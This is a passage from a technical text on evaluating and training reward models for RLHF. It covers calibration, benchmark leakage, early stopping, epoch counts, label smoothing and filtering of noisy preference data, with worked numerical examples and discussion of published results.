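Small numbers of labels can also make the ceiling look too high. If three annotators choose between two responses by flipping coins, either two or all three will agree, and the majority choice will get 75% of the votes on average. A developer who treated those vote shares as the true probabilities would set a ceiling of 75% for a pair that no one can predict better than chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a similar problem in emotion labels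 by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the model.

Sometimes accuracy is so far below the ceiling that these distinctions hardly matter, because there is clearly more to learn. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had groups of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, and put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%. A small network trained on the designers' preferences reached 61.1%, and none of nine existing models exceeded 55%.

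Accuracy can also go much higher when the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. RewardBench 2 checks many of its responses with programs or by hand, for instance to see whether an answer avoids the letter "u". A model that scores 75% there has far more room to improve than one that scores 75% on ordinary human preferences.

### A correct ranking with the wrong confidence

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas log loss also depends on its size. Take two models that each rank 70% of held-out comparisons correctly, one with margins of 1 or −1 and the other with margins of 5 or −5. Their losses are

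0.7 × 0.313 + 0.3 × 1.313 = 0.613 and 0.7 × 0.007 + 0.3 × 5.007 = 1.507.

The first model's loss is below 0.693, the loss from giving each response a 50% chance, and the second model's loss is more than twice that figure. The second model assigns a probability of 99.3% to each of its choices, but three in ten are wrong.

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes it by sorting comparisons into bins of similar predicted probability, taking the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. The model with margins of 1 predicts 73.1% and is right 70% of the time, so its error is 3.1 points. The model with margins of 5 has an error of 29.3 points.

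Such uniform overconfidence is easy to correct. Dividing all the second model's scores by 5.9 would shrink its margins to 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 70%, and lower its loss to 0.611 without changing any rankings. A developer can find the right divisor on the validation set, but one divisor can't help much if the model is overconfident about some kinds of pair and underconfident about others. The correction doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but it matters in reinforcement learning, where multiplying the reward by five makes the KL penalty five times weaker relative to the reward unless the developer adjusts it.

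An easy mistake when measuring calibration on preference data is to use the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator preferred. That response wins every comparison by definition, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* points out that a reward model could then reach zero error only by giving every preferred response a probability of 100%. One solution is to use the probability of the response the model scores higher, and compare it with how often annotators preferred that response.

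In the same paper, adding label noise during training lowered the calibration error on RewardBench. This makes sense if the models were overconfident, since noisy labels shrink their margins. But lower calibration error doesn't make noise desirable, because a reward model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell better responses from worse ones. For example, a model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time.

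Reward models tend to be too confident about pairs that people consider equally good. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave to the response it scored higher in each MultiPref pair. It averaged 84% where annotators agreed on a winner and 76% where most of them called the pair a tie. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority votes averaged 79% and 66%. Training on every individual label instead lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, as one would expect when conflicting labels limit the margins between scores. But the models still did poorly at telling ties from pairs with an agreed winner.

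Across models, better calibration usually goes with higher accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) converted reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 into the probability that each of the four responses was best, and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy. It was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because a small slip can make a good-looking response completely wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports the same pattern on RewardBench. An untuned baseline had 69.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7%, compared with 90.9% and 5.2% for the best trained model. The paper calculated calibration error after sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so these errors are not directly comparable with errors calculated on pairs.

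Part of this correlation follows from how calibration error is calculated. If two models are both 95% confident on average, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, their calibration errors are at least 25 and 10 percentage points. The more accurate model looks better calibrated even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers therefore need to look at accuracy, log loss and calibration together, including when choosing which saved version of a model to keep.

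### Leakage into public test sets

Test questions can get into training data without anyone copying them there. For example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled about 80,000 comparisons from public datasets and trained two reward models, one of which took first place on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test.

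The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B, prompts included. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. A script that looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words shared with the test prompts flagged 5,402 prompts in Liu and colleagues' data. After they removed the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra, 445 flagged prompts remained. The script also flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar, two other popular datasets.

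The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. When Liu and colleagues retrained their models on the cleaned data, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. If leaked prompts had been helping, the scores should have fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences RewardBench tests for. It probably also matters that the known overlap was in the prompts. Llama had written the responses in Magpie Ultra and another reward model had scored them, so a matching prompt did not reveal RewardBench's responses or verdicts.

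This comparison is imperfect because removing the pairs changed the mix of training data, and Liu and colleagues mention using a validation set for early stopping only for the retrained models. RewardBench 2 provides a second check, because it came out later and about 70% of its prompts are human-written and previously unreleased. The original 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% on it and the retrained one 75.3%, a difference well within the sampling error. If the original model had depended on leaked prompts, it should have scored clearly lower than the retrained one.

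Information about the test can also leak through developers' decisions. Each time a team keeps a change because it raised a public score, the test acts a little more like a validation set. Liu and colleagues kept filtering their data after the first release and raised the larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8%. They decided not to release the new models yet, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher scores came from overfitting or from better rewards. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but the drop doesn't measure leakage, because the new questions are harder and have four possible responses instead of two.

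The disagreement ceiling can also help detect leakage. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* treats a score significantly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the score and ceiling calculations don't match, and never as evidence of superhuman performance. The same rule would work for reward models tested on human preferences, but it would miss most leaks. If the ceiling is 80% and leaked comparisons raise a model's accuracy from 68% to 72%, the rule won't flag the score because it is still below the ceiling.

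## When should training stop?

Training should stop when further updates would no longer improve the reward model's predictions on new comparisons. The training loss can't show when to stop, because it usually keeps falling while the network memorises labels. Developers therefore use early stopping, in which they test the model on the validation set as it trains, save copies called checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that does best.

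### The procedure

Before training, the developer chooses how many updates to make between evaluations, and how many evaluations in a row can pass without improvement before training stops. The second number is called the patience.

1. Divide the comparisons into training, validation and test sets, keeping related comparisons together.
2. Train for the chosen number of updates.
3. Compute the log loss on the validation set without changing the model.
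4. If this loss is the lowest so far, save a checkpoint and reset the count of failed evaluations to zero. Otherwise, add one to the count.
5. Return to step 2, unless the count has reached the patience or the training budget has run out.
6. Restore the last checkpoint saved, which is the one with the lowest validation loss.
7. Measure that model once on the test set and report the result.

Suppose the validation losses are 0.66, 0.63, 0.61, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.64. With a patience of three, training stops after the eighth evaluation and the developer restores the model from the fifth. With a patience of one, training would have stopped at the fourth evaluation, probably because of a chance fluctuation, and the developer would have kept the slightly worse model from the third. Longer patience takes more computation but can't raise the validation loss of the model the developer keeps,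 because the best checkpoint so far is already saved.

Zhu and colleagues took the same precautions on HH-RLHF. They evaluated and saved their reward models every 100 updates, with 128 comparisons per update, chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and reported its loss on a test set that wasn't used for training or selection. Evaluating this often takes little extra computation. Scoring a comparison takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so checking 2,000 validation comparisons after every 12,800 training comparisons adds about 5% to the total.

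Evaluating only at the end of each epoch can be too infrequent. The reward model for InstructGPT trained on about 33,000 prompts, 64 at a time, so an epoch was roughly 520 updates. An earlier version had overfitted before the end of its first epoch, so an evaluation then would have come too late to save a better checkpoint.

### Which quantity to watch

Log loss is the natural quantity to watch because training minimises it, but the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not have the highest accuracy. Suppose an early checkpoint ranks 70% of validation comparisons correctly with margins of 1 or −1, and a later one ranks 72% correctly with margins of 5 or −5. Their losses are 0.61 and 1.41, so the procedure above would keep the early checkpoint even though the later one ranks more accurately.

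The later checkpoint's only problem is overconfidence. When the developer divides each checkpoint's scores by the constant that minimises its loss, the losses become 0.611 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.593 for the later one. Comparing losses after this correction is a sensible compromise because it ignores uniformly inflated margins, which are easy to fix, but still uses more information than accuracy does.

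A developer can also choose checkpoints by a measure closer to the model's eventual use. Ouyang and colleagues did this for the language models they trained on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, but further training kept improving reward-model scores and people's ratings of the responses. The team trained the models for 16 epochs and chose the final versions by reward-model score, which had predicted human preferences better than validation loss.

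The equivalent for a reward model would be to optimise a policy against each checkpoint and have people judge the results, which takes far too much compute and human effort to do every 100 updates. Validation loss is an easier measure to use instead, but it has clear limits. When Zhu and colleagues optimised a policy against the ordinary reward model with the lowest validation loss, the policy's true reward still began to fall after a few thousand steps.

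An average over several kinds of comparison can hide large changes in opposite directions. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for one, two and three epochs. The average score on RewardBench 2 was almost the same after one epoch (63.4%) as after two (63.7%). But the safety score fell from 88.0% to 78.4%, while the score on questions with several right answers rose from 47.5% to 62.4%. A developer who cared mainly about safety should have preferred the one-epoch model to the two-epoch model.

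### The effect of a falling learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and developers usually lower it during training. Ouyang and colleagues lowered theirs along a cosine curve, so that after a fraction t of the run it was

0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt))

times its starting value. It was 55% of the starting value halfway through the run and 10% at the end.

This complicates early stopping, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the final model of a short one. If a developer plans two epochs with this schedule, the checkpoint after one epoch has been trained on every comparison once, just like the final model of a one-epoch run, but its learning rate is still 5.5 times as high. Large updates keep the parameters jumping around the values that would give a low loss, and a falling rate lets them settle. The checkpoint will therefore tend to look worse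 than a completed one-epoch run, which makes the second epoch look more useful than it is.

The learning-rate schedule can complicate the decision to stop in other ways. With a short patience, training may end before the falling learning rate has improved the validation loss. And if the validation loss levels off near the end, that may only be because the updates have become tiny, so it doesn't show that a longer run would be harmless.

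The safest solution is to plan several runs of different lengths, let each complete its own learning-rate schedule and compare the final models. Ouyang and colleagues did this for the models they trained on example answers, searching over numbers of epochs. The schedule seems to have mattered little for their reward model. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% gave similar performance, but training for several epochs clearly worsened the validation loss.

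### How lucky the best checkpoint is

Luck inflates the highest-scoring checkpoint's validation score by an amount that depends on how many checkpoints there are and how similar they are. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer measures each on a different set of 1,000 comparisons. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.45 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear to have an accuracy of about 72.7%, which is 2.7 points too high. The bias would be 1.7 points with five checkpoints and 3.6 with a hundred.

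Real checkpoints share a validation set and much of their training, so their errors are strongly correlated. An easy validation set raises all their scores equally, so only the comparisons on which they differ affect the choice. If any two of the 20 checkpoints differ on 6% of the comparisons, the correlation between their errors is about 0.86. The bias is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.86), which reduces it to about 1.0 point. It shrinks further if one checkpoint is truly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on the choice.

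When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest validation score from 20 equally good ones, luck tends to inflate that score. Reporting it is misleading, especially in a comparison with a method that had only one checkpoint, though the choice itself does no harm. Measuring the chosen model on an untouched test set removes the bias, provided the developer doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

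### Too few comparisons to hold any out

With 500 comparisons, a validation set of 50 would measure an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of 6.5 points, which is too imprecise to choose between checkpoints. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the prompts into five groups and trains five models, leaving out a different group each time. Each model's loss on the group it was not trained on gives a validation curve. The developer averages the five curves, finds the number of epochs with the lowest average loss, and trains a final model on all 500 comparisons for that number of epochs.

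Five-fold cross-validation uses every comparison for validation once, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points but requires five extra training runs. The final model has no validation curve of its own, and it trains on 25% more data than the models that determined its stopping point. The lowest average loss still slightly underestimates the loss on new data, so an unbiased estimate needs either new comparisons or another round of cross-validation around the whole procedure. Ouyang and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation in their test on held-out annotators, but they used it to measure accuracy.

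Another option is to train on all the data and stop according to the training loss. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) did this for simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk. Its method learns from preferences and from examples of good and bad behaviour, and retrains the reward model as more data arrives. The examples needed few epochs and the preferences needed more, so no fixed number of epochs suited every round. Training stopped once the loss had changed by less than 10% of its latest value three times in a row, with an upper limit of 256 epochs that it rarely reached.

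Brown and colleagues say that this rule worked well at balancing learning against overfitting, but they don't report checking it on held-out comparisons. They came closest to testing it with a rival method, which they ran with a dynamic number of epochs and with a fixed one, two, four or eight. The dynamic version produced the best policy in three of the eight combinations of task and feedback, and the worst in three.

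The rule also has a weakness, because it detects when the training loss has levelled off rather than when the model starts to overfit. A network that memorises fast enough to cut its loss by 12% at every update would keep training until it reached the limit.

The rule would probably stop training much too soon for a reward model trained on text. The loss starts near 0.69 and may fall by less than a fifth over hundreds of updates, so the real change per update is far below 10%. With 64 comparisons per update, random differences between batches would change the measured loss by about 10%, so the rule would stop training by chance, probably within a few dozen updates. Cross-validation is the better choice wherever the extra runs are practical, as they usually are with so little data.

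### Why a short run can help

Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why stopping early works. Their Theorem 3.1 considers a set of options whose rewards all start equal, and a single update based on the whole dataset. At the start every margin is 0, so every comparison pulls with the same strength of 0.5. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount. For any two options a and b, the difference in score after the update is

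r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)],

where α is the step size. (If the loss is an average over n comparisons, the formula needs an extra factor of 1/(2n), which Zhu and colleagues' proof leaves out. This changes only the scale.)

Their example has 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 and one comparison of options 1 and 3, which option 3 wins by luck. If option 1 wins 731 of its comparisons with option 2, wins minus losses come to 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. After one update, option 1 has the highest score and option 3's score has barely moved.

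With a step size of 1 and the averaged loss, about ten updates bring the difference between options 1 and 2 close to its true value. Option 3 would eventually overtake option 1 and rank first, but only after about 600 updates. A developer who stops between those points will choose the right option. Early stopping would normally end training in this range, because the validation loss hardly improves after the first ten updates.

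Zhu and colleagues conclude that a short run penalises rarely compared options, but it does so only relative to options with many net wins. In the example, option 3 ends up well above option 2, although both have a true reward of 0. Wins minus losses also depends on how often an option is compared, as well as on its quality. An option that wins 55% of 1,000 comparisons scores 100, while one that wins 90% of 50 comparisons scores only 40. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards after one step may still be far from the true ones.

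In text data, almost every response appears only once or a few times, so counting its wins gives little information. But the same calculation works for features of responses. If a model's score is a weighted sum of features and all the weights start at zero, the first update changes each weight in proportion to its feature's count in preferred responses minus its count in rejected ones. Suppose again that annotators prefer an answer to a dodge in 90 of 100 comparisons. The weight on answering grows by 80 units, while the weight on a typing error in a single preferred response grows by one. A network therefore learns general rules well before the details it needs to memorise exceptions.

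Unlike the model in the theorem, a real reward model starts from a trained language model instead of zero, its features change during training, and its first epoch consists of hundreds of updates. If the margins stay small, those updates add up to roughly one large step on the whole dataset, because each comparison's gradient is still weighted by about 0.5. But many margins are no longer small by the end of a useful epoch. The theorem therefore explains why a short run favours common patterns, but not why training should stop after exactly one epoch.

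### One epoch or two?

The convention of training reward models for one epoch rests largely on developers' experience. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for several epochs quickly led to overfitting, even with their remedy for repeated responses. Cohere had similar problems in a second epoch, and Verhoeven and colleagues' small reward models did best on validation data after one epoch. Malik and colleagues list Meta's Llama 2 (2023) among the recipes that use a single epoch, and Lambert's 2026 textbook describes one epoch as the norm.

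Some developers had already departed from the convention by 2024. Malik and colleagues name several reward models trained for two or more epochs, including Skywork-Reward, but note that their developers don't discuss any experiments behind the choice. They count one dataset paper, HelpSteer2, as an example of both practices, so their classification is not fully clear. To examine the question, they trained 120 reward models, varying the starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. The table shows the RewardBench 2 scores of the models that started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and were trained on Tulu 3's preference data.

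| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.000003 | 60.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% |
| 0.00002 | 55.6% | 52.9% | 49.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch added about 3 points and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, every extra epoch made the model worse. A higher learning rate can partly substitute for more epochs, since one epoch at the middle rate scored almost the same as two at the lowest. Part of the benefit of a second epoch may come from making up for updates that were too small in the first. But that can't explain all of the benefit, because two epochs at the middle rate still beat every one-epoch run in the table.

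The gains from a second epoch were smaller elsewhere. Malik and colleagues gained 1.1 points when they trained the Tulu model on the Skywork data, and 0.3 points for the Qwen model. Two of their reward models with the same listed settings differed by 0.9 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance.

Malik and colleagues also point out that eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two epochs. Each was the best for one combination of starting model and training data, and some were far from the top overall. If the second epoch made no difference and the team had tried both lengths equally often, about nine of the eighteen would have had two epochs. The count is good evidence that two epochs don't always do harm, but it doesn't show that two are generally better. The team also chose these models by their scores on RewardBench 2 itself, so the scores contain some selection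 bias.

Their downstream experiments allow four comparisons between reward models whose listed settings differ only in the number of epochs. The reward models chose the best of 16 responses in one use and provided the reward for reinforcement learning in the other. The last two columns give the average scores of the resulting responses or policies on standard tasks, such as mathematics and coding.

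| Starting model, data and learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu after reinforcement learning, both datasets, 0.000001 | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
| Tulu before reinforcement learning, Skywork data, 0.000003 | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Tulu before reinforcement learning, Tulu data, 0.000001 | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
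| Tulu before reinforcement learning, Tulu data, 0.00002 | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for several epochs does not inherently hurt downstream performance. The best-of-16 results support this for a second epoch but not a third. In reinforcement learning, the model trained for more epochs did slightly worse in all four comparisons, but three of the differences are half a point or less, and four comparisons are too few to establish a pattern. Each reinforcement learning score also comes from the policy's best checkpoint, which would hide any damage that appeared later in the run.

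### Two hypotheses about the conflict

Extra epochs may do harm mainly when the labels are noisy. If labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model and the correct margin is 1, raising the predicted margin from 1 to 5 more than doubles the expected loss. If the better response always wins, the same change lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.007. A second epoch that enlarges margins could therefore hurt a model trained on human labels but help one trained on perfectly consistent labels. This would explain Malik and colleagues' results if their labels were unusually consistent. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu data, but they don't report how consistent its labels were.

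The evidence on whether noisy labels cause overfitting is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that randomly drawn labels led to overfitting on HH-RLHF, but test accuracy did not fall significantly when they used the same set-up on a dataset of summaries, so noisy labels don't always cause a visible decline. Wang and colleagues saw validation loss rise in a reward model trained on the tenth of HH-RLHF that probably had the cleanest labels. Neither team trained on the same pairs once with noisy labels and once with noise-free ones. Zhu and colleagues' set-up would make this comparison easy, because the model that supplies their true rewards could also always label the response it scores higher as better.

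The other hypothesis is that overfitting appears in log loss before it appears in accuracy. Growing margins raise the loss on every wrongly ranked pair, but accuracy falls only when more pairs change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Ouyang and colleagues' warning about training for several epochs concerns validation loss, whereas Malik and colleagues measured accuracy. Both findings could be correct if a second epoch increases the margins but keeps accuracy the same or improves it slightly.

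The two teams also used different kinds of test. Ouyang and colleagues' validation comparisons came from the same source as their training data, while RewardBench 2 has its own prompts and mostly checks for definite mistakes. A second epoch could make a model worse at predicting its annotators' choices but better at spotting such mistakes. The delay in accuracy also can't explain everything, because accuracy eventually fell in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF. To test the hypothesis, a developer would need to record log loss and accuracy on the same held-out comparisons throughout a run of several epochs, then repeat the run with different random seeds.

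## What besides stopping early reduces overfitting?

Early stopping ends training before the network has memorised too much, without changing the labels, the comparisons or the network. Other methods change one of these so that memorising becomes harder or does less harm.

### Labels that follow the model's predictions

Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the labels during training. Each comparison of responses A and B has a label y, which starts at 1 if the annotator preferred A and at 0 otherwise. After each epoch, the method moves the label towards the model's own prediction:

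new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where β is between 0 and 1. The next epoch trains on the new labels, treating y as the probability that A is better.

Whether a label persists depends on how fast the model learns the pair. For example, two pairs share no options, and each has a true margin of 1. Annotators compare the first pair 1,000 times, with the better option winning 731 times, and the second pair once, with the worse option winning by luck. β is 0.01, each epoch is one update, and an update changes a pair's margin by 0.001 × (number of comparisons) × (average label − predicted probability).

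The first pair's margin gets close to 1 within a few dozen updates, before the labels have moved much. From then on the predictions match the average label, so moving the labels towards the predictions hardly changes that average, and the margin settles at about 0.96. The second pair's margin grows a thousand times more slowly, so the model still predicts about 50% and the label moves towards that. After 500 updates the label has fallen from 1 to 0.52, and the margin has stopped at about 0.05 in favour of the wrong option, whereas ordinary training would keep increasing it without limit.

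Zhu and colleagues' Theorem B.1 states that the method stops changing the rewards and labels only when all rewards are equal, which would mean that long training erases everything the model has learned. But the update rule they give can stop at any set of rewards, because neither the rewards nor the labels change once every label equals the model's prediction. The proof wrongly uses one shared label for the comparisons that A won and those that B won, which moves the labels for B's wins towards the wrong probability.

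In text data, almost every pair appears only once, so the method has to work through features that many comparisons share. Suppose again that annotators preferred an answer to a dodge in 90 of 100 comparisons, and that after one epoch the network gives the answer a 90% chance in all of them. With β at 0.7, the value in Zhu and colleagues' text experiments, the label for the answer becomes 0.93 in the ninety and 0.63 in the ten. The average is still 0.9, so the best single reward margin for all 100 is still 2.2, but distinguishing the ten from the ninety now reduces the loss by much less. This helps if the ten original labels were mistakes, but if they came from dangerous prompts where dodging was right, the new labels wrongly favour the answer before the network has learned the exception.

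In the experiments on relabelled HH-RLHF data, ordinary training soon overfitted, but the test loss under iterative smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. Larger models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because their predictions made better labels. A policy trained against the smoothed reward model also kept gaining true reward. On a dataset of summaries, ordinary training and iterative smoothing produced similar losses and accuracies, but the policies' true rewards differed substantially.

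Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could harm the model. Restoring checkpoints is a form of early stopping, so some of the steady improvement may come from early stopping.

### Fixed label smoothing

A simpler method is to train on a target of 1 − ε instead of 1 for every preferred response. The margin that minimises the loss for a pair with a single label is then log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 if ε is 0.1. Cohere's target of 0.999 for its most trusted labels is a very mild version of this.

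Fixed smoothing limits how confidently a network can memorise a wrong label, but memorising it still lowers the training loss. Fixed smoothing also shrinks margins that many comparisons support. In the example of answers and dodges, an ε of 0.1 lowers the average label from 0.9 to 0.82 and the best shared margin from 2.2 to 1.5. The ten exceptions' labels for the answer stay at 0.1, whereas iterative smoothing moves them to 0.63.

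Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested fixed smoothing on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 comparisons reached 72.1% accuracy on 8,000 held-out comparisons without smoothing and 71.5% with it. When trained on 40,000 comparisons, it reached 68.8% without smoothing and 68.5% with it. On RewardBench, across two models and both amounts of data, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 3.9. These results show no reliable gain in accuracy. Smoothing could still improve log loss, which the tests didn't measure, since it mainly limits the size of the margins. Neither Yang's team nor Zhu's compared fixed smoothing with the iterative kind.

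### Removing or correcting doubtful comparisons

Developers can also deal with bad labels before training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without flipping a quarter of the labels, and found that selecting responses by the proxy's score damaged true reward more when the labels were noisy.

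Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained an initial reward model on all the HH-RLHF training data, used it to score both responses in each comparison, and ranked the comparisons by the absolute difference between the scores. They then trained a new reward model on only the top 40–90% and optimised a policy against it. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the ones annotators had preferred in the test set. The table gives the policies' best win rates, with the share of comparisons kept in brackets.

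| Starting model | All data | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Lin and colleagues chose the best subset size using the same 512 test samples on which they report results, so luck inflates the last two columns. Randomly discarding 40% of the data raised Mistral's win rate by 4.5 points, which suggests the size of the inflation, since discarding data at random should not help. But luck could inflate the random subsets' scores just as much, and filtering still beat them by 6 to 9 points on all three models, so the gain over random selection is probably real.

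It is less clear that filtering made the reward models better at predicting preferences. Their accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons stayed about the same. Their "calibrated accuracy" rose, but this measure, the average probability that a model gives to the preferred response, also rises when a model becomes overconfident. For example, if a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, increasing its margins from ±1 to ±5 raises its calibrated accuracy from 59% to 70% but more than doubles its log loss.

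The paper's theoretical argument has a related problem. It relies on the squared gap between the loss on the recorded label and the loss under the true probabilities. For one comparison, this is (1 − p)² × m², where p is the probability that annotators prefer the recorded winner and m is the margin. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that training data should have a high p. But comparisons with a high p usually also have a large m. If the reward model is accurate, the product is 0 at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.078 near a margin of 1.3 and falls to 0.020 at 3. A pair on which annotators split evenly therefore contributes no error by this measure, so the formula doesn't explain why dropping the closest pairs would help.

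Wrong labels are a better explanation. GPT-4 judged 512 training comparisons 12 times each. It agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of comparisons with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained only on the comparisons with the smallest differences fell below 50% accuracy. Wang and colleagues had found much the same when training on the comparisons with the lowest margins.

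Lin and colleagues' filter misses some wrong labels because it ignores the sign of the score difference. If the initial model scores an answer 2.2 higher than a dodge in all hundred comparisons, the ten labels that favour the dodge get the same rank as the other ninety and stay in the data. Wang and colleagues' ranking by signed margin would put those ten at the bottom.

Neither ranking can distinguish a mistake from a correct label that the initial model hasn't learned to predict. If the ten prompts were dangerous, removing them removes the only evidence that refusing can be better. Discarding close pairs makes the reward model less suited to best-of-N sampling, which has to choose among the highest-scoring responses. These are often close in quality, and a reward model trained only on obvious differences has had little training in telling them apart. Lin and colleagues found that performance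 generally declined when they kept less than 50–60% of the data. They think the remaining comparisons taught the models too simple a preference.

Collecting more labels for doubtful comparisons keeps the hard ones in the training data. Lin and colleagues reject this as too expensive, because estimating p to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels for most pairs. But finding out which response is better takes far fewer. If each annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. A developer can collect extra labels only for the comparisons that the initial model flags as doubtful, and correct the wrong labels instead of deleting the whole group.

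### Restricting how the network changes

Weight decay and dropout are the standard ways to reduce overfitting in neural networks. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so a parameter stays large only if the training gradients keep counteracting the shrinkage. It does very little at the learning rates typical for reward models. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a common setting, each parameter shrinks by one part in ten million per update, or 0.01% over 1,000 updates. A much larger coefficient could destroy useful knowledge along with memorised labels, because weight decay pulls parameters towards zero rather than towards their values in the original language model.

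Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a particular text from a few of them. It also makes the margin between the two responses' scores noisier, since the responses usually lose different values. Yang and colleagues' main comparison of methods includes neither weight decay nor dropout, so it doesn't show how much either would help.

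The most extreme restriction tested was to freeze the language model and train only a small scoring network on top. Held-out accuracy was 63.9% with 40,000 comparisons and 63.8% with 400,000. This model had little capacity to memorise, but it also could not use the extra data.

Yang and colleagues' own method lets the whole network change but keeps it working as a language model. The new final layer that outputs the score usually starts with random parameters, and training it can distort the features that the rest of the network learned earlier. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the old final layer beside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden state, the list of numbers into which the network turns a text, and training minimises

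(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the second term of the loss gets smaller as the original language-model output layer gives the preferred response a higher probability. A change to the hidden state that helps the network memorise a label but makes it worse at generating text therefore increases this term. The method needs no additional data and only one network.

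The table shows accuracy for the Gemma model after training on 400,000 and 40,000 comparisons. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. Both differ from the training data in their prompts and responses.

| Test | Ordinary, 400,000 | With text loss, 400,000 | Ordinary, 40,000 | With text loss, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
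| Held out from the same source | 72.1% | 73.2% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 79.8% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 73.0% |

The gain on data from the same source is modest but grows when data is scarce, as expected from a method that reduces overfitting. The larger gains on HHH-Alignment suggest that much of the benefit comes from handling distribution shift better.

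The gain was larger on RewardBench. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 comparisons, a version of the method raised the average score from 68.2% to 78.3%, above the 76.3% that ordinary training reached with ten times as much data. But about 60% of that gain came from the reasoning category, where scores in this experiment were very unstable. Fixed label smoothing alone raised the reasoning score from 57.9% to 79.7%, and another change to the loss lowered it to 43.6%.

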